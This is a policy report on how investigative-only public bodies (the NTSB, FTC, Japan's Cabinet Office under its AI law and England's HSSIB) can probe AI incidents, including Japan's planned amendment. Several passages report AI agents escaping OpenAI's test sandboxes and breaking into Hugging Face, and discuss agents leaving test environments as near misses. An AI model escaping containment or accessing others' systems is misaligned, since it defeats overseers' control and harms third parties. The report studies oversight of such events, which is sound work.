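# What governments can do after an AI incident when they hold investigative powers only

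## What investigative powers alone allow

Some public bodies have investigative powers only. After an accident, a security breach or the discovery of a dangerous product, they find out what happened, publish an account and give advice, but they cannot punish anyone for what they find. Their job is narrower than that of a regulator, which usually investigates whether a company broke the law and, if it did, can fine it or order it to change.

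Governments arrive at this arrangement in different ways. Japan chose to regulate all AI lightly. The official *Outline of the Act on Promotion*, which summarises its 2025 AI law, lists investigating cases and giving advice alongside the aim of being "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI". In American aviation, lawmakers split the work between two agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration issues licences and takes enforcement action against licence holders.

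### Incidents, near misses and frontier developers

There is no settled definition of an AI incident. For that reason, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a voluntary US reporting hub, uses two terms from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, "AI incident" and "AI hazard", to cover both confirmed harms and situations likely to cause harm. Legislators have since written their own definitions, which tend to be narrow. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition from 2027. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no escape by an AI system has so far clearly met that definition.

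At the other extreme, *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), written for the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a system. This is a structured argument that the system does not threaten national security, with evidence for each claim. Any event that weakens one of those claims would then count as an incident. For example, if a developer had claimed that its model cannot help a technically skilled amateur find and exploit software flaws, and someone then showed that it can, that would be an incident even if nobody had used the flaw it found.

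An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use caused harm or breached limits set for the system. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a security flaw that would have let an AI system leave its test environment, though it did not leave. Ortega found that reporting regimes in nuclear power, aviation and high-risk biology cover near misses or early warning signs as well as actual harm. This lets investigators learn about problems before they cause harm.

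A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Ortega uses the British government's wording, under which a frontier system must "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company can therefore stop being a frontier developer if its models don't improve while its competitors' models do.

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from the sandboxes, or closed environments, where OpenAI was testing them. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was an AI incident regardless of how much damage it did, because the agents breached their limits. It is much less clear whether it was also a reportable event under the various statutes.

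### Five powers

After an AI incident, a public body with investigative powers only can do some or all of four things: ask questions, compel evidence, publish findings and give advice. It cannot impose a sanction, though discussions of "investigation" tend to treat all five powers as one.

Any official can ask a company for information, and the company may answer out of goodwill, or because silence would look bad, or not at all. Such requests can still bring in a good deal. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts that reviewed major computer security incidents, relied entirely on voluntary cooperation. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), a set of answers from the cybersecurity agency that convened the panel, reports that people from about 100 organisations came forward with information in the board's first two reviews. That figure does not measure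 what they kept back. The same document records the administration's support for a law that would have given the board a limited power to demand information it could not get by asking.

At least in the United States, compelling a company to provide evidence works through the courts and can be slow. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, describes the steps in an overview of its powers (FTC 2025). The commission issues a subpoena, which is an order to testify or hand over documents, or a civil investigative demand, which can also require written answers. The company may petition the commission to narrow or cancel it. If the petition fails and the company still refuses, the commission goes to a federal district court, which can order the company to comply. The company can be held in contempt of court only if it defies that order. The NTSB's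 subpoenas follow a similar process under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the federal transport statute. A company can therefore hold out for some time with little legal penalty, which could matter a lot where the evidence is computer logs that someone has to decide to keep.

Investigators also face limits on what they can publish. These may be the limits that matter most for AI, because much of what explains an incident (how the company trained the model, how it tests and monitors it) is commercially secret. The FTC may publish information that serves the public interest, but section 6(f) of the FTC Act (text on govinfo) bars it from publishing trade secrets or confidential commercial information. The NTSB, by contrast, may disclose information about a trade secret to the public to protect health and safety, once it has notified those concerned and given them a chance to comment.

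A company can lose customers over a damaging report, but the report is not a sanction, because it does not oblige the company to pay or do anything. In Title 49, Congress further separated the NTSB's findings from liability by barring the use of any part of the board's accident reports in civil suits for damages over matters the reports cover.

A safety recommendation is an investigator's published advice. The law may require the recipient to respond, but the recipient decides whether to follow it. A recommendation can become a rule if a body with more power adopts it. In November 2023, for example, the Federal Communications Commission adopted protections against the hijacking of mobile phone numbers, and its chairwoman noted that it was acting on the Cyber Safety Review Board's recommendation.

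A power to "recommend" changes can be a power to order them. Ortega's proposal would let a government agency recommend changes to AI companies' safety and security arrangements, and the companies would have to implement them. The proposal usefully separates this "security-strengthening" authority from an "intelligence-gathering" authority, which covers access to the AI system, documents and technical results. An agency with just the intelligence-gathering authority would have investigative powers only.

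A sanction is a penalty or binding order imposed for the conduct under investigation. When the FTC has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, it can bring a case before an administrative judge, order the company to stop, and seek civil penalties in court if the company violates that order. It can also ask a court directly for an injunction.

### Punishing the refusal and not the incident

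Some bodies have power even though they cannot impose sanctions.

If an airline skips an inspection and a part fails in flight, the NTSB cannot fine the airline for the skipped inspection. But under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly and without authority conceals or withholds a part of the crashed aircraft faces up to ten years in prison, and breaking some of the board's investigation rules carries a civil penalty of up to $1,000 for each day the violation continues. The board can enforce those rules in court itself or ask the Attorney General to do so. These obstruction penalties punish people for refusing to provide evidence, destroying it or falsifying it, even when the airline did nothing wrong.

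"No sanctions" therefore describes two different regimes. A company may lawfully decline to answer a request-only inquiry, but in a compulsory inquiry the investigator can legally require documents, data or testimony, and a court can enforce the demand.

In the Hugging Face breach, for example, the most useful evidence would be the transcripts, which record each agent's actions and, where OpenAI kept it, its written reasoning. If investigators could only request the transcripts, OpenAI could refuse without breaking the law. Investigators with compulsory powers could demand them and take OpenAI to court to get them. Deleting them to frustrate the inquiry could also be an offence, if the law behind the inquiry punished the destruction of evidence. In neither case could investigators fine OpenAI for the breach itself.

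An American company could legally ignore questions from the Cyber Safety Review Board, but it probably could not legally lie in response. Section 1001 of Title 18, the general federal law on false statements, makes it a crime to lie knowingly to a federal body about a material matter, even in answer to a voluntary question. An inquiry that can only request information can therefore have some legal protection against false answers but none against refusal, so a company that wants to hide something will presumably decline to answer.

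Some obstruction penalties are very small. Under Title 15 of the U.S. Code, a company that fails to file a report the FTC has required forfeits $100 a day, starting thirty days after a notice of default. The FTC raises this figure for inflation, but no plausible adjustment would make it large enough to deter a frontier developer. But an individual who wilfully makes a false statement in a required report, or destroys or falsifies a company's documentary evidence, faces up to three years in prison.

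Rob Silvers, then a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, argued for giving the Cyber Safety Review Board subpoena power on the ground that it would rarely use it. The Record quoted him as saying that the NTSB "almost never uses it, because it doesn't need to". Silvers was making the case for a bill, and his observation doesn't show why companies cooperate. Airlines and manufacturers may do so because they want to or because they know the NTSB can subpoena them if they don't, and the observation fits both explanations equally well.

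### Where five real bodies stand

The table places five bodies by the five powers, with a last column for obstruction penalties.

| Body | Ask | Compel | Publish | Advise | Sanction | Obstruction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's Cabinet Office, under the 2025 AI law | Yes | No | Yes, on the usual reading | Yes | No | None in the law |
| NTSB | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cyber Safety Review Board (former) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | None for refusing |
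| FTC, when it runs a study | Yes | Yes | Yes, except trade secrets and confidential business information | Yes | Not through the study | Yes |
| Canada's Privacy Commissioner (law as of early 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but can apply to a court | Yes |

Some of the table's entries are hard to classify, Japan's most of all. Under Article 7 of Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), businesses that develop or use AI "must cooperate" with the government's measures. Under Article 25, however, the government's AI headquarters, whose affairs the Cabinet Office handles, may only "ask for" cooperation from private parties. It is debatable whether a company that ignores such a request breaches Article 7, but the law sets no penalty or other consequence either way, so Japan belongs with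 the request-only inquiries.

Japan's power to publish also depends partly on interpretation. Article 16 covers guidance, advice and the provision of information. The official outline also lists "announcement", and Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* takes the view that the government may disclose information publicly.

The NTSB hears appeals against penalties and licence decisions by the Federal Aviation Administration, so it can overturn another agency's sanctions. Its own investigations still end with a finding of probable cause and a set of recommendations.

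Canada's privacy commissioner is a borderline case of a regulator with investigative powers only. Under the federal private-sector privacy act as it stood in early 2025, the commissioner could summon witnesses and demand records, and obstruction was an offence with a fine of up to C$100,000. The commissioner could not order a company to change its practices but could ask the Federal Court to do so.

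### Two hard cases

An agency with full enforcement powers may choose to open only a study. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission order companies to answer written questions about their business, including for wide-ranging studies with no specific law enforcement purpose. One such study led to a 2016 report on firms that assert patents. Through a study like this, the FTC can only compel answers, publish findings and give advice, which makes it a pure case of investigative powers.

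Even when the FTC seeks only a report from a company, it can open an enforcement case if the answers give it "reason to believe" that the company broke the law. It can also share confidential information with other enforcement agencies, within limits. "Investigative powers only" therefore has to describe the body rather than the particular inquiry, and the FTC does not qualify.

A body that cannot punish may still leave the people who give it evidence unprotected, because it may pass that evidence to other agencies. The NTSB, for example, may give information about trade secrets to another federal department that requests it for official use. The reporting hub proposed by Croxton and colleagues has the same problem. They wanted to house it in a standards agency because that agency has no enforcement role, but they also suggested that its staff might share incidents with the Justice Department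 and the FTC, with steps to "minimize retribution" against companies that had come forward. A company needs to know where its answers can end up. The law can settle this by treating evidence as a protected disclosure, which cannot be published or used against the person who gave it.

The other hard case involves no public power. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, conduct its own investigation. From outside this resembled an official inquiry, because METR asked questions, examined what had happened and published a report. An investigator invited in by the company may well see more than an official who has a subpoena but no technical staff.

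But METR was there with OpenAI's consent. Under such an arrangement, the company can decide who investigates and what they may look at, and the investigator has no legal means of obtaining anything the company withholds. If OpenAI had stopped cooperating halfway through, METR could have said so publicly, if its agreement with the company allowed it, but it could not have asked a court to compel cooperation. Fischer and Presta complain more broadly that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system escapes. A private evaluation improves the quality of what is disclosed, but the company still makes those decisions. It therefore falls outside the definition, though its findings may be the best evidence a public investigator ever gets.

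## How Japan investigates by request

Japan conducts its request-only inquiries under the AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025 and took full effect that September. Since then, the government has questioned one prominent company, reviewed how well the Act works, and begun drafting an amendment that would add duties and penalties.

### What the Act lets officials do

Article 16 contains most of the investigative power. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a news report on the review of the Act, the government gathers information under this article on trends in AI development and use. It also analyses cases in which someone developed or used AI for an "improper purpose" or by an "inappropriate method" and infringed people's rights and interests. It uses the results to give businesses and others guidance, advice and information, and to take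 "other necessary measures".

Gathering information on trends is a broad task that covers both development and use, and it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. Analysing cases is much closer to what an accident investigator does, but the wording for it is narrower. A sexualised image of a real person, made without consent, easily fits that wording. An AI agent that leaves its test environment through an unnoticed flaw fits less well. There may have been no improper purpose, and investigators would still be trying to find out, among other things, whether the company's test method was "inappropriate".

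Sources disagree about how strong the Article 7 duty to cooperate is. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), describes it as a duty to "endeavor to cooperate", a non-binding form common in Japanese legislation. The government's outline on Japanese Law Translation uses the firmer "shall cooperate" in both its Japanese and English versions. The official wording is probably the better guide, since FPF worked from a machine translation. The difference is small in practice because the duty carries no penalty.

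### Whether the government can name a company

The Act does not expressly allow the government to name companies that refuse to cooperate, but it doesn't forbid it either. FPF cites Japanese press reports that the government would probably have the authority to publish names for serious infringements, and calls this "name and shame" enforcement.

That reading depends on two vague phrases in Article 16, "provision of information" and "other necessary measures". The word "announcement" in the official English outline adds little support, because it looks like a loose translation. The Japanese half of the same document has only "provision of information" at that point, and describes it as something the government gives to businesses and others.

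Telling the public which product had infringed people's rights fits reasonably well under providing information. Naming a company because it didn't answer a letter is harder to justify, since not answering is not itself an infringement. Article 32 of Japan's Administrative Procedure Act also forbids officials to treat anyone unfavourably for declining to follow administrative guidance, and a company could argue that publishing its name as a punishment breaks this rule.

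FPF thinks publicity could still be a powerful deterrent because Japanese business culture puts a high value on corporate reputation. That may be true of Japanese companies, but most frontier developers are American, and it is less obvious that they would lose many customers if the Japanese government criticized them.

### Why the Act has no penalties

The main reason was investment, where legislators worried that Japan was falling behind. FPF reports that a Cabinet Office summary of the Act cited a Stanford University ranking that put Japan twelfth in the world for private AI investment. According to FPF, the drafters avoided strict rules and penalties so that companies would feel free to invest and experiment. They were also following a Japanese tradition of governing technology through voluntary guidelines, on the view that detailed rules for a fast-moving field soon go out of date.

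The drafters could also cite other laws. The Japanese text of the official outline on Japanese Law Translation places the new Act alongside the criminal code and the laws that govern particular industries. The police can already act if a fraudster uses AI to steal money, and a bank's regulator can act if the bank misuses AI. On this view, the AI Promotion Act only has to help the government understand what is happening, and other bodies can punish wrongdoing.

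Both arguments are reasonable, but they are better reasons for leaving out sanctions than for leaving out compulsion. A rule about how to build a model affects every developer every day, while a duty to answer questions after a serious incident places very little burden on a company until it has one. Such a duty is unlikely to keep many investors away from Japan.

Other laws show that a light regime can include compulsory powers. According to FPF, South Korea's AI law gives a ministry significant investigative powers and the authority to order corrections, yet caps fines at 30 million won (about $21,000). Japan's own Consumer Safety Investigation Commission can demand evidence about consumer accidents, although its job is to find causes and not to punish. The AI Promotion Act's drafters could have copied that model and still kept their promise not to penalise AI development.

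Relying on existing laws also leaves a gap, because they may not cover the conduct. A frontier developer testing an unreleased model, for example, may not be doing anything that an industry regulator supervises.

### The Grok inquiry

In January 2026 people on X, Elon Musk's social network, were using its chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to curb the images and sent it written questions. On 16 January the minister responsible for AI said X had not yet responded. xAI, the Musk company that develops Grok, had announced restrictions on such images on 14 January.

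The government had asked X to make a change and to provide information. By 16 January, X had announced a change but provided no information. It is unclear whether X answered later, or whether the government went on to give it formal guidance under Article 16. The inquiry had only recently begun when the minister spoke, so X may have been slow to answer rather than refusing to.

Japan can't take much credit for the restrictions, because xAI had other strong reasons to act. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked access to Grok. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom had opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, under a law that allows fines of up to a tenth of a company's worldwide revenue. The Cabinet Office's letter may have added a little to the pressure, but its effect can't be separated from the rest. A case in which only Japan made a request would be a better test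 of its influence.

The missing answers are more informative than the restrictions. When a regulator that can impose large fines pushes a company to change a product, users in other countries often benefit, and so can governments with weak powers. But those governments can't rely on other governments in the same way for information. If X answered Ofcom's questions about its safeguards, the answers would not automatically reach Japan's Cabinet Office, and they might not cover Japanese users. The Cabinet Office would have to wait for a foreign regulator to publish or share what it had learned.

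This was also close to the easiest kind of case for Article 16. The images had already harmed real people, and anyone could see them online. Officials could establish that something had gone wrong without X's help, but they needed it to learn why the safeguards had failed and what X had known. If an incident happened inside a developer's own test systems, officials might need the company's help even to learn that it had happened.

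### The government's own assessment

In October 2026 the Cabinet Office set up a working group to consider whether Japan needed different AI legislation. It had seven members: three professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of an AI company and a representative of Keidanren, the main business federation. The minutes of its first meeting, on 28 October, record the opinions of individual, unnamed members rather than positions the group had agreed on.

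According to 日本時事新聞, one opinion in those minutes was that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 works in some places but not in others, and that it might be time to require some kinds of disclosure by law. This fairly mild criticism implies that some companies do answer when the government asks, although the refusals attract a lot of attention.

Another comment was that Article 16 presupposes that someone's rights have already been infringed, and that it was not written as a punitive measure. The group therefore had to consider whether the government could ask for a report when there was only a risk of infringement. This matters a great deal for near misses, such as when an agent finds a way out of its test environment and an engineer stops it before anyone's rights are infringed. Officials could still ask about the incident as part of their general information-gathering, but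 on the member's reading, the power to analyse cases would not apply.

According to a comment in the minutes, laws for particular industries mostly govern situations close to actual use, such as a hospital using software to treat patients, so none apply while a developer is building a model or experimenting with it. The Act's drafters left enforcement to existing laws, which in effect left this stage without enforcement. The Hugging Face breach, which began in testing, is the sort of event that falls into this gap.

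Members had reservations about going further. One argued that AI legislation should not cover every risk, since privacy law and industry rules already cover many of them. Another worried that companies would become overcautious if they couldn't tell whether the law applied to them. There was also concern that a stricter law would burden only domestic companies if Japan could not make foreign ones obey, which would be an odd result when the strongest models come from overseas.

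Those cautions are mostly about how widely to regulate and whom Japan could reach. They are not a defence of voluntary inquiries, since someone could accept all of them and still want a narrow law obliging a few developers to answer questions after an incident.

### Companies that did not cooperate

Three weeks later, on 18 November, the group circulated an outline that provided stronger evidence. *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), 日本時事新聞's report on the outline, quotes an admission that the government had carried out inquiries under Article 16 and that some businesses had not cooperated.

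The group did not identify the businesses or the inquiries. X may be one of the businesses, but nothing in the outline confirms it. The group also gave no number of refusals, so it is unclear whether they were common. Because it was arguing for new powers, it had some reason to emphasise failures. Still, this is an official acknowledgement that companies have declined to help when the law called for cooperation but attached no consequences to refusal. It is decent evidence about request-only inquiries, but it has no direct bearing on inquiries that can compel evidence without being able to punish the underlying conduct, because Japan has not tried those with AI.

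By then the group had also heard from six companies: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The submissions from Sakana AI and OpenAI are not public. Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts by developers "insufficient" and supported binding rules for frontier developers only, including a duty to report serious incidents. Google asked the government to avoid a rigid approach and, if it did require incident reports, to limit them to events such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted any reporting duty to cover only what was necessary and to take care over trade secrets, and it wanted the same rules to work for foreign providers.

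Google's proposal would spare companies a lot of paperwork, but it would exclude near misses. It would probably also exclude the Hugging Face breach, unless someone could show serious damage in Japan.

### The planned amendment

The working group proposed keeping the 2025 Act's approach for most AI and making an exception for the most capable systems. It wrote in its November outline that regulating AI development and use as such would not be appropriate. New duties would apply only to providers whose AI could play a central part in causing serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a terrorist attack with biological weapons, or could cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. The duties would also cover foreign providers if people in Japan used their services to a certain extent. A company that only built someone else's AI into its own product would probably not have the same duties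 as the original provider.

On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined the bill itself. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), a Jiji Press news agency report, describes the bill's main elements. The table compares these and the working group's more detailed plan with the present law.

| | AI Promotion Act of 2025 | Outlines of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
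| Questions from the government | Company may decline without penalty | Company must report when asked |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Duty to report |
| Safety measures | None required | Required of providers of advanced AI |
| Government's response | Guidance and advice | Recommendations, then orders |
| Penalties | None | For disobeying an order or breaking the duty to report |

The working group described the penalties as "indirect", meaning that a company would not be punished simply for having poor safeguards. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of a report by the Kyodo news agency, says officials who judged a company's safeguards inadequate would first recommend improvements. If the company ignored the recommendation, they could order it to act, and it would face a penalty only if it still refused. The summary also mentions a duty to stop AI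 from unexpectedly entering other companies' servers, which closely matches what happened to Hugging Face.

The amendment combines a penalty for refusing to report with binding orders to improve safeguards, two powers that Japan could have adopted separately. The penalty punishes obstruction, which directly addresses the working group's finding that some companies would not cooperate. With that power alone, Japan could have made its inquiries compulsory while still holding investigative powers only. A binding order is a sanction, and the companies' refusal to answer questions does not by itself show that Japan needs one. The argument for orders has to rest on other grounds, chiefly the fear that a powerful model could do serious damage while its developer was still considering the government's advice.

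Some of the gaps that members identified in October may remain. The working group wrote that the government must be able to collect information quickly when serious harm has occurred or might occur, but in its outline the automatic duty to report covers only serious harm that has occurred. The government could demand a report on a near miss, but it would first have to hear about it from somebody else. The duties also fall on companies that provide AI services. OpenAI is such a company, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether its obligations would extend to a model it was still testing and had not released.

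The size of the penalties is uncertain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for companies that disobey orders, up to a year in prison for individuals, and on-site inspections. It also describes penalties for false reports and a power to name companies that ignore recommendations or orders. Neither the Jiji report nor the summary of Kyodo's report gives an amount or mentions inspections, and the working group's outline of 18 November left the type and maximum level of the penalties undecided. These details are best treated as unconfirmed until they appear in an official text or a major news organisation confirms them.

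A penalty of 100 million yen, if the reported figure is right, would be modest for a frontier developer. Papers prepared for the working group list a maximum civil penalty of $1 million in California and other US states with similar laws, and a maximum of 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million in the European Union. A company with a strong reason to keep something from investigators might simply pay the penalty. The reported power to name companies could matter more, and it would at least remove the doubt about whether the government may name them.

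As of early December 2026, the 2025 Act remains in force unchanged. The government has an outline and intends to finalise the bill early and submit it to parliament. Faisal expects it to do so in the ordinary session of 2027, which usually opens in mid-January.

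## Accident boards that do not assign blame

Most accident boards can legally demand evidence about an accident but cannot punish anyone for causing it. Boards have long worked this way, but Japan has not yet tried this approach with AI.

The model for accident boards that do not assign blame comes from civil aviation. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that governs international flying, requires a country where an aircraft crashes to hold an inquiry, and Annex 13 to the treaty sets out how. The current edition of *Annex 13* (2024), published by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, makes prevention the "sole objective" of a safety investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. A no-blame investigation, in any field, is one whose sole purpose is to prevent a recurrence.

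Annex 13 also gives other countries a right to take part in the inquiry, which Japan did not have when it asked X about Grok. When an American-built aircraft crashes abroad, the NTSB takes part as the official US representative. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, a country that lost citizens in the crash can send an expert, who may visit the scene, see the facts that the lead investigators release and receive the final report.

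The phrase "no blame" can mislead, because these investigators name companies and describe their failings. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) summarises its investigation of a Greyhound bus that hit three parked lorries near Highland, Illinois, in July 2023, killing three passengers. The board found that the driver had left the road because of fatigue, and that Greyhound's failure to deal with his repeated unsafe driving had contributed to the crash. It did not decide whether Greyhound had broken the law or owed anyone money, and it addressed its eleven new recommendations to federal agencies and industry groups as well as to the company.

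### An NTSB investigation, step by step

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an aircraft operator must notify the board immediately of an accident, or of certain serious incidents that fall short of one, and must file a written report within ten days of an accident. Crew members attach their own accounts if they are fit to write them. Federal law requires the board to investigate every civil aviation accident in the country.

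The duty to preserve evidence also begins immediately, before anyone issues a subpoena. The operator must keep the wreckage and all records about the aircraft and its crew, including the contents of the flight recorders, until the board takes custody or releases them. Nobody may move wreckage except to free people, protect the public or prevent further damage to it. The operator must also keep internal documents and memoranda about the accident until the board says otherwise. Without a rule like this, an AI developer could keep deleting logs on its usual schedule until an investigator told it to stop.

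An investigator-in-charge runs the fieldwork. The board's staff can enter the site, copy or take away records, question anyone with relevant knowledge and issue subpoenas, which can cover phones and other personal devices. The board alone decides when and how to test evidence and extract data, so a manufacturer cannot take apart a failed component before the board is ready. Its inquiry has priority over those of other federal agencies, except when a crime is suspected. Each witness may bring one representative, who can be a lawyer but may not add to the witness's testimony or speak for the witness's employer.

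The US National Transportation Safety Board does not have experts on every aircraft and engine. Under its party system, it invites organisations whose staff, products or activities were involved in the accident to lend it technical specialists. An airline, an engine maker and a pilots' union might all join. Only the Federal Aviation Administration has a right to take part. The specialists work under the board's direction, and they may not hold legal positions or represent claimants or insurers. Where practicable, the board also excludes people who were directly involved in the accident.

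Parties get early access to the facts and accept strict rules in return. Their representatives sign an NTSB statement that forbids parties to withhold information relevant to the investigation. A company that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must tell the board and hand over the findings. Parties may not release information from the investigation without permission. The board can expel a party that breaks these rules.

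A manufacturer's engineers may try to steer the inquiry away from their employer. The rules limit this by letting parties help establish the facts and propose findings, including a probable cause, but leaving the decision on the cause to the board alone. Having several parties probably helps too, since an airline has good reason to challenge an engine maker's account. It is less clear that this would work for an AI incident inside a single company, where the developer might be the only party that understood the system.

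The investigators first assemble a factual record, which the board publishes in a docket. The board then issues a report that gives one or more probable causes and, in many cases, safety recommendations. It can issue an urgent recommendation earlier if lives are at risk. By September 2025 it had made 15,682 recommendations to more than 2,500 recipients, but it could not order any of them to act.

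The full process is slow. The Highland report appeared 22 months after the crash, and in that time a frontier developer would probably have replaced the model under investigation. An AI board working at that speed would need to publish interim findings to be of much use.

### What the law protects

In the United States, the rule that keeps NTSB reports out of damages suits protects little beyond the board's conclusions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) distinguishes the board's accident report, which contains the probable cause, from the factual report by its investigators. Only the board's report is inadmissible. A victim's lawyer can therefore take the facts to an expert and ask for an independent opinion on the cause.

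However, the expert cannot simply rely on the board's conclusions. In *Olympic Air, Inc. v. Helicopter Tech. Co.*, a court in Washington state struck an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that drew on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

*Title 49—Transportation* gives cockpit voice recordings their own protection. A court can give litigants an unpublished recording only if they could not have a fair trial without it, and must then restrict its use to that case. The board may still refer to the recording when it makes recommendations.

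These rules do not shield an airline from its regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration takes part in the investigation, sees the facts as they emerge and can collect its own evidence for enforcement. Prosecutors can also bring charges. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the NTSB carried out a no-blame investigation, and prosecutors charged the car's safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

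English law offers air accident reports less protection. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Scott Hoyle v Julia Mary Rogers and Another* (2014), which followed the crash of a Tiger Moth in 2011. A passenger, Orlando Rogers, died, and his mother and sister sued the pilot, Scott Hoyle. They wanted to use a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), which had concluded that Hoyle flew a loop too low to recover from the spin that followed.

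Hoyle objected, and the transport department and the airlines' trade association supported him. They feared that witnesses would hold back if their evidence could help someone sue. According to HFW's *Landmark English Court of Appeal decision upholds admissibility of accident investigation reports* (2014), a law firm's account of the case, the court admitted the report both for its facts and as expert opinion, and left the trial judge to decide how much weight it deserved. The court observed that claimants already used such reports to build their cases, with no apparent harm to the AAIB's work.

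That observation is fair, but using a report as a guide is different from putting it before a judge. The law had been unclear until then, so the court had little experience of reports being used as evidence. Britain's rules are also inconsistent. HFW points out that the regulations for marine accidents do keep investigators' reports out of court.

English law did protect the raw evidence. Under the rules the Court of Appeal described, the government could not release witness statements, crew communications, medical details or cockpit recordings for any purpose other than accident investigation, unless a court decided that justice required it. This is almost the reverse of the American arrangement, which restricts the use of investigators' conclusions but leaves most of the facts available.

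England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients, has wider protection than either. Under the *Health and Care Act 2022*, its investigators can enter hospitals, seize documents and require anyone to answer questions. It is an offence to refuse without a reasonable excuse or to knowingly give false information. People may still decline to incriminate themselves or to hand over legally privileged material.

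The Act calls the evidence that HSSIB holds for its investigations "protected material". HSSIB's staff commit an offence if they knowingly reveal it without authority, and most other public bodies cannot use their own powers to seize it. Lawyers cannot use HSSIB's reports in civil or criminal cases, employment tribunals or professional disciplinary hearings without the High Court's permission. MDU Journal's *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body*, published by an organisation that defends doctors, presents this as an exchange in which doctors must cooperate and HSSIB must keep their evidence confidential.

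The confidentiality has limits. A schedule to the *Health and Care Act 2022* lets HSSIB pass on material to deal with a serious and continuing danger to patients or the public, or to help prosecute someone for obstructing HSSIB. The High Court can order disclosure if the interests of justice outweigh the harm from disclosure, including the risk of deterring future witnesses. HSSIB can also publish protected material in its own reports if it judges that the benefit to patients outweighs the same kind of harm.

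| | NTSB | AAIB (rules described in 2014) | HSSIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it compel evidence? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can claimants use its report in a damages suit? | No | Yes | Only with the High Court's permission |
| Are witness statements confidential? | Often public, though anyone can object | Yes, unless a court orders release | Yes, with listed exceptions |
| Can regulators see the evidence? | Yes, the aviation regulator takes part | Only for accident investigation, unless a court orders release | Only under the listed exceptions |

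None of these laws protects a company from angry customers or from a regulator that gathers its own evidence. The HSSIB rules cover material that HSSIB holds. If a frontier developer gave transcripts to a similar body, that body could keep its copies secret, but a claimant or regulator could still demand the originals from the developer.

### Boards that can compel evidence

Accident boards that do not assign blame can usually still compel evidence, and companies know this when they decide how much to volunteer. The Court of Appeal noted that the AAIB receives a high degree of cooperation and rarely has to rely on its powers. Silvers makes a similar remark about the NTSB, but neither remark shows why companies cooperate.

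Some companies resist investigation, as the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found. The CSB investigates industrial accidents on much the same model as the NTSB. It can issue subpoenas but cannot fine a company for an explosion.

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing eleven people. The CSB served subpoenas on the company in 2010 and 2011, but Transocean argued that the board had no authority to investigate the accident. The CSB's *Statement from Chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso* (2014) recounts that in March 2013 District Judge Lee Rosenthal ordered the company to comply. Transocean then asked for a delay while it appealed.

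The Fifth Circuit refused the delay in July 2013. By then Transocean had resisted the subpoenas for nearly three years, according to the trade magazine report *Transocean ordered to turn over subpoenaed documents to CSB* (ISHN, 2013). The court upheld Rosenthal's order in September 2014, more than four years after the explosion (Fifth Circuit, 2014).

ExxonMobil contested a smaller part of the evidence. In February 2015 an explosion at its refinery in Torrance, California, threw a 40-ton piece of debris about 100 feet. According to a later CSB statement, the debris landed within five feet of a tank containing thousands of gallons of modified hydrofluoric acid, which is highly toxic. This was a near miss within the accident, which could have been far worse had the debris hit the tank.

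The CSB sent ExxonMobil seven subpoenas containing 380 requests. The company refused 56 of them (FindLaw, *United States of America v. Exxon Mobil Corporation*), and a district court enforced only about half of those. The board appealed over parts of five requests, all about the acid and the refinery unit where the company stored it. In *United States v. Exxon Mobil Corp* (2019), an appeals court in California ruled for the board.

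The ruling came in December 2019, nearly five years after the explosion. The CSB had published its final report in 2017, so it won the right to the information too late to use it in that report.

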